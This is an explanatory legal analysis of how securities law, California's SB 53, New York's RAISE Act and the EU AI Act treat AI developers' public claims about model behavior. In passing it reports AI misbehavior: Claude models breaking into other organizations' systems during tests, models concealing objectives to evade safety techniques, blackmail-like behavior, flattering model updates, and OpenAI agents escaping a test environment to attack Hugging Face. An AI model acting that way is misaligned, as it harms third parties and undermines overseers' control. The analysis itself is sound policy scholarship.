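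A wrong test score is the easiest statement to attack, because it gives a quantity for a named model and whoever calculated it knows where it came from. The SEC and federal prosecutors have already pursued a similar claim. Quinn Emanuel recounts that Kubient, an advertising company, told buyers of its shares that its AI product had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products, when according to the SEC the company had analyzed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. A correct score can also mislead, for instance if the developer tested the model without the system prompt that users get, or quietly dropped the conversations about factual errors. A correct score, fairly presented, protects the company, because investors who were told that the model fails 8% of the time can't later complain that it sometimes failed.

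A promise about process is fraud only if, when the company made it, the company did not intend to keep it or knew that it couldn't. Breaking the promise later may be bad faith or a breach of contract, but it doesn't make the original statement false, and a statutory safe harbor for forward-looking statements may also protect a listed company. But a developer that writes, in the present tense, "outside experts test every new model before we release it" has described a current practice, as SolarWinds did, and one skipped test contradicts the word "every". Investors would still have to show that the skipped test was material and that someone responsible for the statement knew about it.

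The remaining elements depend less on the wording. All four sentences are public and could affect the price of traded shares, so the connection with securities transactions would be fairly easy to show. If the company is listed and a newspaper publishes the internal results, investors could point to the resulting fall in the share price as their loss. If the price doesn't move, their case would probably fail, and only the SEC could continue. If the company is private, the investors must have relied on the sentence, and a fund is much more likely to have relied on a 92 percent score in a sales presentation than on a paragraph about honesty in a spec.

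By these standards, even the more factual sentences in the published specs are fairly cautious. Anthropic's claim that the constitution "directly shapes" Claude's behavior could be true even if Claude often departed from the text. OpenAI's claim that its public Spec is "fully consistent" with the behavior it intends is bolder because of the word "fully". A single internal instruction to train a model against one of the Spec's rules would contradict that claim, but unintended failures by the model would not, however many there were.

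## Statements that were true and have gone stale

A fraud claim depends on what was true when the company made its statement. Developers revise their models so often that a sentence about a model's behavior can be accurate when published and wrong a month later. American securities law has no general rule requiring a company to update such a sentence. It imposes two limited duties, one of them disputed, and requires listed companies to describe themselves again in scheduled filings.

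### Correcting and updating

The duty to correct applies when a company learns that a statement it believed was true was actually false when the company made it. Courts broadly accept this duty because the company made the false statement and is usually the only one that knows it was false.

Anthropic, then still a private company, made a correction of this sort in 2026. On July 30 it disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, Anthropic explained that the search had missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident from January 2026. The July count was therefore too low when Anthropic published it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts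 and found no other case as serious. A listed company would have had a duty to correct such a count if it had presented the count as complete and the missing incident was material.

The duty to update, where it exists, covers statements that were true when a company made them but that later events made misleading. Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations is closer to this type. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised the estimate from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing the cybersecurity incidents. If the earlier estimate was an honest opinion under the *Omnicare* test, only a duty to update could have obliged the company to revise it.

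Developers often discover a behavior long after it began, so it can be hard to say which duty applies. Suppose a test in May shows that a model flatters its users. If the model already did so in February, when the company wrote that it didn't, the company has to correct the statement. If an update in April caused the flattery, the February statement was true and the company may have no duty at all. To tell these cases apart, the company needs records of which version was running when.

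### The split among the appeals courts

Polaroid began selling Polavision, an instant home-movie system, in the late 1970s, and it did badly. In November 1978 the company told shareholders that Polavision's costs still exceeded its revenue. It did not disclose further bad news, including production cuts, until the following February. In *Backman v. Polaroid* (1990), the full federal appeals court in Boston threw out a jury verdict for the investors because the November statement described past results and was still correct. But the judges added that if a statement has a "forward intent and connotation" on which people can be expected to rely, the company may have to say more when circumstances change.

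The New York appeals court went a little further in *In re Time Warner* (1993). Time Warner had more than $10 billion of debt and had announced that it was seeking "strategic partners" to invest in the company. As the search faltered, it began considering a sale of new shares on terms that would hurt existing shareholders. The court found the company's hopeful remarks about the partnership talks too indefinite to need updating, but let the investors proceed on a narrower theory. Under that theory, a company that announces a goal and how it plans to reach it may have to disclose an alternative plan once it is seriously considering one. The Philadelphia court also recognizes a duty to update, but mostly for fundamental matters such as a takeover, and has refused to apply it to ordinary earnings forecasts.

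In *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), investors argued that Abbott, a medical company, should have revised its annual report when it received a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration. Abbott had filed the report on March 9, 1999. The letter, sent eight days later, threatened serious consequences over quality control in Abbott's diagnostics business. Abbott eventually paid a $100 million fine and withdrew many of its test kits. The court in Chicago ruled against the investors. "We do not have a system of continuous disclosure," Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote. He explained that a report can be corrected only if it was wrong when the company filed it, and that Congress had chosen to have companies report at intervals.

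Courts that accept a duty to update reason that investors rely on a forecast or plan until someone withdraws it, and that the company is the first to know when it no longer holds. The Chicago court took the opposite view in *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), holding that courts applying Rule 10b-5 must judge a statement by the circumstances in which the speaker made it, so later events can't turn it into fraud. Opponents also worry, as the Boston judges did, that companies would say less if they had to monitor every sentence forever. Congress gave opponents some support in the 1995 statute that protects forward-looking statements, by specifying that the statute creates no duty to update them.

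The Supreme Court has never resolved the split. The appeals court for the western states, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has not clearly settled the question either.

Even in New York or Boston, the duty would probably not cover most of a spec. "The assistant should correct factual errors" is forward-looking only in a loose sense, and a failure by one version of the model doesn't mean the company has abandoned the aim. The duty is more likely to cover a safety framework, which usually combines a goal with a specific way of reaching it. If Anthropic had been listed while preparing the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, investors could have argued under *Time Warner* that it should have disclosed any plan to drop a published commitment while it was seriously considering one. They would still have had to show the commitment was material, and in Chicago they would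 probably have lost even if it was.

### Scheduled reports and sudden events

Listed companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, and a shorter quarterly report, Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters. The annual report must describe the main risks to the business, and most companies must report any material changes to those risks in the quarterly ones. The company doesn't have to revise the old report, but it has to file new statements that are true at the time of filing.

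For the largest companies, the annual report is due 60 days after the year ends and quarterly reports are due 40 days after the quarter ends. An event early in the fourth quarter can therefore go unreported for about five months. The incidents that developers have disclosed were shorter than that. OpenAI reversed the flattering GPT-4o update in about four days and the accidental cut in GPT-5.2's thinking time in 25 days, so a quarterly report could only have described either one after it was fixed. President Trump has proposed replacing quarterly reports with half-yearly ones, which would lengthen the wait.

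Companies use Form 8-K to report events that investors should hear about before the next regular report. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, compare it to a breaking news bulletin. A company must generally file one within four business days of an event on the SEC's list. Some events, such as bankruptcy, always require a filing, while others require one only if the company decides they are material. The list also includes a company's conclusion that investors should no longer rely on its past financial statements. AI developers have no comparable obligation to withdraw a system card.

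The SEC added material cybersecurity incidents to the list in 2023, as Item 1.05. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident, but it must decide without unreasonable delay. The company then describes the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

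Item 1.05 fits AI misbehavior poorly because it covers only harm to the reporting company's own systems and the information in them. If a Claude model deleted customer records on Anthropic's servers, that could qualify, since the SEC says accidents can count as incidents. A model that breaks into another organization's network may create a reportable incident for that organization but not for the model's developer. A model's flattery or dishonesty doesn't qualify, however many users it reaches.

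### The proposal for an AI incident report

Strauss and colleagues want to close this gap by copying the cybersecurity rule. They propose a new Form 8-K item for material AI incidents and a standing annual-report section on a company's AI strategy, governance, risks and dependencies. The SEC would issue guidance on what counts as material. Their examples of material incidents include systematic model failures, major outages and errors that force a company to compensate or assist many customers.

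To show that the current rules leave a gap, they collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings that mentioned AI, made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results. They also cite an analysis by the software company Arize AI, which found that 56% of the 500 largest American companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 annual reports, and an academic study that found such disclosures superficial. These figures show that companies rarely report AI incidents on Form 8-K, but not how many material incidents they left out. Reports may be rare partly because few incidents were important to shareholders.

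Strauss and colleagues prefer reporting based on consequences to rules based on a model's technical capabilities, because companies and courts already understand materiality. For behavior specifications, relying on materiality is also the proposal's main weakness, because such a rule would catch failures that cost a lot of money but miss many that mainly hurt users. The bigger the developer, the more harm its model can do to users before the harm matters to the share price. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering model update so quickly that an executive could reasonably have concluded investors wouldn't care.

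It would also apply only to companies that file public reports. When Strauss and colleagues wrote in October 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did. Strauss and colleagues blamed the JOBS Act of 2012, which raised the number of shareholders at which a private company must start reporting from 500 to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. The act also excluded employees paid in shares from the count. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse these changes. Anthropic has since listed its shares and must now file public reports, but other developers can still grow very large without doing either.

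### Registration statements and Section 11

A company that sells shares to the public faces a stricter rule for its registration statement, the document that contains the prospectus for investors. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable if the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. Buyers don't have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and they usually don't have to prove that they relied on the statement or even read it. They must show that their shares came from the offering it covers.

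The company has very few defenses, though it can reduce the damages by proving that something else made the price fall. Its directors, the underwriting banks and everyone who signed the statement are also liable, but they can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true. Section 11 also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules required the company to include. The *Macquarie* ruling, which excused pure omissions under part of Rule 10b-5, does not excuse them under Section 11.

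Courts judge whether a registration statement was true on the date it took effect. If a developer states in one that its assistant never deletes files without asking, an update that breaks this behavior the day after that date does not make the statement false. If the update went out the day before, the statement was false, and the company can be liable even if none of its staff had noticed.

### Risks that have already happened

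Staleness causes a particular problem in risk factors, the passages in which a company warns of what might go wrong. Companies often reuse them from one filing to the next, and a warning that something "could" happen may remain after it has happened.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private data from hundreds of thousands of users over about three years. Its parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its last annual report that such problems could harm the business. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Ninth Circuit ruled in *In re Alphabet* (2021) that this could mislead investors, because Alphabet had not told them that some of the risks had come true. Google had already fixed the flaw, but the court did not accept that this made the episode immaterial to a business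 that depends on users' trust. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court extended the reasoning in *In re Facebook* (2023). Facebook warned in its annual report for 2016 that other parties might misuse its users' data, but it had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained data on millions of users. Facebook argued that the warning concerned damage to its business, which hadn't yet occurred. The court let the claim proceed because Facebook had presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. The Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

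Courts elsewhere have been less receptive. The appeals court that covers Michigan held, in an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, that warnings are about the future and imply little about the present. The New York court's 2026 ruling on Gap, which makes an exception for ubiquitous risks, falls between the two positions.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed a registration statement on Form S-1, the usual form for a first public sale of shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages concerned risks. Several passages directly concern whether the company's models behave as it says they should.

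Anthropic said some of the misbehavior had already happened. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the four break-ins during cybersecurity tests. In one case the model found a password, used it to take administrator control, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. It also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as writing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", the sort of wording that would have helped Alphabet.

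Other passages describe possibilities. Nolan reports that Anthropic said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". If Anthropic's researchers had already found that their measurements were becoming less reliable by the time the registration took effect, investors could use *Facebook* to argue that the company had presented an existing problem as hypothetical, though they would need internal results to prove it. Having disclosed that the models had become better at this would help Anthropic, because a careful reader could infer that the decline might have started.

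Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes Anthropic's warning that flaws in current models could spread to later ones in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate". The company also said that it may not identify a significant acceleration in its rate of development until afterwards. These warnings imply that a sincere statement about a model's behavior in Anthropic's other publications could be wrong for some time before the company finds out.

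In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that the company had treated alignment problems as mostly prosaic and considerably played down the danger. That criticism may be fair, but a reassuring tone is not enough for a Section 11 claim, which would require investors to identify a particular fact that Anthropic misstated or left out.

Anthropic amended its registration statement before any shares were sold. The first amendment, filed on November 2, added third-quarter results and new language about the Responsible Scaling Policy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic said there it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17. The SEC declared the registration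 effective the next day, according to Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026). A Section 11 suit would have to be based on the text in force on November 18, not on the October version that newspapers had covered.

Anthropic's closing announcement (2026) says the offering closed on November 20, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the price rose on the first day of trading, November 19. Section 11 compensates buyers only for a fall below the offering price, so nobody has damages to claim under it while the shares trade above $83, even if the prospectus contained errors.

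Anthropic now has to keep its own warnings current. If the company meets the definition of accelerated progress in January 2027, for example, the November statement does not become false under Section 11. No Form 8-K item requires Anthropic to announce the change. Rule 10b-5 might, but that depends on the disputed duty to update. The statutory protection for forward-looking statements would not cover the November statement, because it excludes initial public offerings. As a newly listed company, Anthropic has until March 31, 2027, to file its first annual report. It could not safely repeat "may imminently" there if the event had already occurred.

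### A broken behavior, day by day

Suppose a developer's product page contains the sentence "Our assistant asks before it deletes a file." On day 0, a Tuesday, the company ships an update, and the assistant starts deleting some files without asking. The company discovers this through monitoring on day 9. On day 13 executives decide that the problem is material, and on day 20 engineers ship a fix. The table lists the company's duties under federal securities law. Some state AI laws set separate deadlines for updating published safety documents.

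| Day | Listed developer | Unlisted developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0: the update ships | No duty to correct the earlier sentence, which was true | The same |
| 9: monitoring shows the fault | If the fault is material, must correct any false claim made since day 0; duty to update older claims depends on the court | The same in principle, but it matters only if someone is trading its shares |
| 13: executives find it material | Must file Form 8-K by day 17 if the fault is also a cybersecurity incident; otherwise no deadline | No filing |
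| 20: the fix ships | The sentence is true again; no separate duty to announce the fix | The same |
| Next quarterly or annual report | Must report material changes in risk and must not describe the fault as hypothetical | No report |

Between day 0 and day 9 the company may repeat the sentence innocently, for example in a release note. Without scienter, this false statement wouldn't be fraud, but the company would have a duty to correct it once the monitoring results came in. If a marketing manager repeats the sentence on day 10, after reading those results, the company's problem is much more serious because the manager had reason to know the sentence was false.

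If the fault is material, executives who know about it on day 9 also can't lawfully sell their shares until the public knows. The same applies at an unlisted company where employees are selling stock to outside investors. Otherwise, an unlisted developer has little to do under securities law unless it is raising money. If it closes a funding round on day 15, it has to make sure that what it told the investors is still accurate that day, because that is when they buy. Investors often require the company to confirm its earlier statements at closing, which amounts to making them again.

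The result would be different if the listed developer had copied the sentence into a registration statement that took effect on day 5. The sentence was false that day, so the company could be liable under Section 11 even though its monitoring didn't reveal the fault until day 9. If the registration statement had taken effect the day before the update, there would be no Section 11 claim over the same 20 days of deleted files.

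### Dated specs and undated pages

The sentence on the product page is riskier for the developer because it has no date. In its 2008 guidance on company websites, the SEC took the position that leaving old material online does not in itself republish it or create a duty to update it. This assumes that a reasonable reader can tell that the material describes an earlier time. Where that isn't obvious, the SEC advises companies to date the material and move it to a separate section of the site. Someone who reads "our assistant asks before it deletes a file" on an undated page on day 12 will naturally take it as a claim about day 12.

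A spec dated three months earlier is easier to defend. OpenAI dates each version of its Model Spec, so an investor would struggle to argue that the October 2025 text was a new statement about a model released the following spring. The date protects the company less if it labels an old version as current or links to it from a new product announcement, because either could amount to repeating the old statement.

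But a date protects the developer more than the reader. A customer who opens the spec on day 12 can see when it was written, but not that an update on day 0 made the model break one of its rules. If the developer also listed the model versions it had checked against the spec, the customer could see that the new version was missing. But the list would be a factual claim that somebody could prove wrong, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to publish only the date.

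## Laws that forbid false statements by AI developers

Since January 1, 2026, California has banned certain false statements by AI developers, even if no investor read them. New York's version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both bans cover only statements about catastrophic risk and the developer's own safety framework, so they apply to few sentences in a model spec. The European Union instead requires developers to give documents to officials, some of which the public may never see.

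### Who California's SB 53 covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and other later training. Most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

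The threshold measures computing power, not ability, so the act may not cover a developer that trains an equally dangerous model more efficiently. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does one of three things in that incident: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property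 damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and listed the concessions legislators had made to its opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

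### What developers must publish and report

The act requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, called a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. For each topic, the act requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The act doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be or specify which tests the developer should run.

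Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Large developers' reports must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

Each developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. It could reasonably decide that a change to the system prompt, like the one behind Grok's antisemitic comments, doesn't require a new report, because the weights stay the same. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. When they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so a company can lawfully follow a new policy for up to 30 days before publishing it. The act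 sets no standard for the justification. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had been its framework under SB 53, the single sentence the company gave to explain the February 2026 revision might have been enough.

Developers send other information only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers give California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

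The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 probably didn't meet the definition, since no injuries came to light and Anthropic found no evidence that the models were trying to evade oversight.

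### The bans on false statements

No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. Both bans extend beyond the documents the act requires, so a statement in an interview, a blog post or a confidential report could violate either one.

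Under SB 53, the attorney general doesn't have to prove scienter or show that anyone bought shares, relied on the statement or lost money. The act exempts a statement only if it "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose an executive writes that the company watches every cybersecurity test around the clock, and sincerely believes it, but never asked the people who run the tests. That would be a weak case for securities fraud, but it could violate SB 53 because the belief wasn't reasonable. The act doesn't define "materially" or specify which side has to prove good faith, so judges will have to decide both.

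Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the act. That sum probably wouldn't deter a company with billions in revenue. The act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a false sentence on five web pages might count as one violation or five. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but doesn't face the fine.

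Under SB 53, large developers can also be fined for failing to comply with their own frameworks, which makes a promise about process much riskier than it is under securities law. A company that skips an outside test promised in its framework has violated the act, even if the promise was sincere. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a failure to comply. The company can protect itself by making a vaguer promise or by changing the framework before it skips the test.

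### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the amendments brought the act close to California's law. The two laws contain the same bans on false statements, with the same exception. They also share thresholds for computing power and revenue and a definition of catastrophic risk. They differ mainly in deadlines, penalties and administration.

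| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for publishing a changed framework | 30 days | 30 days |
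| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's 72-hour clock can start before the company reaches a formal conclusion, so the company gains nothing by delaying that conclusion. But the SEC's clock for cybersecurity incidents starts only when the company decides that an incident is material.

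New York's amended text, which the State Senate printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks. The California provision lacks those words. New York's new office can also write rules that require more reporting or publication, for example about what a developer learned after an incident. California's emergency office has no comparable power. A demanding regulator could therefore make New York frameworks more specific and easier to check, but the office hasn't begun this work and could be timid.

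Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the New York office, including their owners, addresses and contacts. They must renew it every two years and whenever the information materially changes, and the office can fine them $1,000 for each day that they fail to correct false information. The law thus imposes the duties to correct and update that courts have argued over in securities cases, but only for facts about the company, so a developer doesn't have to update the statement when a model's behavior changes.

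The amounts in the table match those in *Violations* (New York State Senate, 2026), the current penalty section of the state's code. The act expressly creates no right for private individuals to sue over violations. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

### Public pages and confidential reports

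Under these acts, a developer describes the same models in public documents and in confidential reports to officials. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) argue in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that any disagreement between the two creates two legal risks for the company. The state could sue under the AI statute, and investors or consumer protection authorities could use the confidential report as evidence that the company knew its public statement was false.

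Pao and colleagues, partners at Cooley, use Cruise as their example. Cruise's public account of the October 2023 accident left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Federal and state rules required Cruise to report the dragging, and the full account became public only after California suspended the company's permit. As Pao and colleagues read the 2025 ruling, the judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found that they differed enough to support claims of both falsity and scienter.

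Records can also conflict when nobody intends to deceive. In one hypothetical case from Pao and colleagues, a transparency report describes an incident-reporting system that covers one family of models. The chief executive then tells investors that the company has such a system for everything customers build on its models. A narrow definition can also make a statement misleading. Suppose a company tells investors that it had "no safety incidents" because nothing met the narrow definition in SB 53. If its models had broken into other companies' networks that year, most readers would feel misled, and a court might agree.

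Claims that become outdated after publication are harder to manage. A developer may publish a system card in March and discover in May that its monitoring misses many of the model's attempts to get around restrictions. It reports this to California in its next quarterly summary. SB 53 doesn't require it to revise the card until it releases a new or substantially modified model. But an employee who repeats the card's reassuring claim in June could hardly defend it as reasonable, because the company has already told the state otherwise.

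A company's statements to the public and the state can be consistent and still false, and few people are in a position to notice. Both states exempt the confidential reports from their public records laws, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have made developers publish the assessments of internal use that now go only to officials. California's emergency office will begin publishing anonymized annual summaries of incidents by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided they explain the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years, which could help a later investigation but doesn't help customers now.

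The new laws will also produce evidence of who knew what. Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk, and the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 contain a similar requirement. These summaries will make it harder for executives to plead ignorance as Kyle Vogt did in the Cruise case.

### The European route

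The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation unless the model is free and open-source and has no "systemic risk". The act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, so the EU's rules can cover models that the state acts miss.

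Most large developers intend to comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the European Commission published in July 2025. According to Chan, signatories submit their model specs under Measure 7.1 to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The AI Office could compare the spec it receives with the one on the developer's website, and could ask whether OpenAI's public Spec is "fully consistent" with the behavior the company intends. No law in California or New York requires developers to give officials their specs.

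Submitting a spec does not oblige the developer to show that its models follow all of it. Chan thinks signatories may have to document that their models follow the spec on behaviors related to a systemic risk. A rule against deceiving or manipulating people could qualify, since the Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. The duty probably doesn't extend to other behaviors. Failing to obey the law, for instance, isn't a listed systemic risk, so signatories need not assess it.

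Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include intentionally or negligently giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The power to fine began on August 2, 2026, a year after providers' duties took effect. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, didn't postpone this power.

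### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported on February 10 that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which had been in effect for less than six weeks. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a newly released coding model that Sam Altman had said was the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required special safeguards at that level against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before the release.

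OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that the framework requires the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It had found no long-range autonomy in its tests, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. It also conceded that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests.

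Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored the bill, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, because its weaker previous model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the act requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

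If the state claimed that OpenAI had lied about complying with its framework, the company could point out that it had published its interpretation and the reasons for it, which is good evidence of good faith. Its defense would be weaker against a charge that it failed to comply, because the good-faith exception wouldn't apply and a judge would have to decide what the framework meant. If the safety report changed the rule instead of explaining it, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework and a justification.

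The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office does not appear to have announced any penalties under SB 53 since then.

### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but the next month it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 29. His office added that it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

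Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The California Attorney General's Office announced the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accusing OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". According to the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own internal policies. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. None of these allegations has yet been tested at trial.

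Those assurances are close to what SB 53 covers, because they concern how a developer manages the danger of cyberattacks by its own models. But the complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state may still bring SB 53 into the case, because the unfair competition law allows suits over violations of other statutes. Under the older laws, the attorney general does not have to prove that a statement concerned a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The state can also ask for an injunction under these laws, which could change how OpenAI tests its models.

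### Whether federal law has displaced the state acts

Federal law does not appear to have displaced either act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order in which President Trump sought to limit state regulation of AI. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though Congress could override it or a court could strike it down. In March 2026, Cooley still described the states as acting in the absence of federal legislation. In early October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described the Trump administration's new safety framework as self-regulatory. On November 10, Ziosi treated SB 53 as a law California was still putting into practice while the federal government considered similar questions.

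California's legislators wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The state's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers meet the act's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, and New York's act contains a similar option. Neither option affects the bans on false statements, which would remain in force unless Congress or a court removed them.

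### Behaviors that these laws leave out

A company can comply with both state acts and still publish false claims about most of what its spec covers. The table applies to a large developer that is subject to both acts and has signed the EU's Code.

| Subject of the claim | Do the state bans on false statements apply? | Must the developer document adherence for the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes |
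| Evading the developer's control | Yes, if the possible harm is catastrophic | Yes |
| Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Yes | Yes, as part of managing systemic risk |
| Honesty toward users | No | Possibly, as protection against harmful manipulation |
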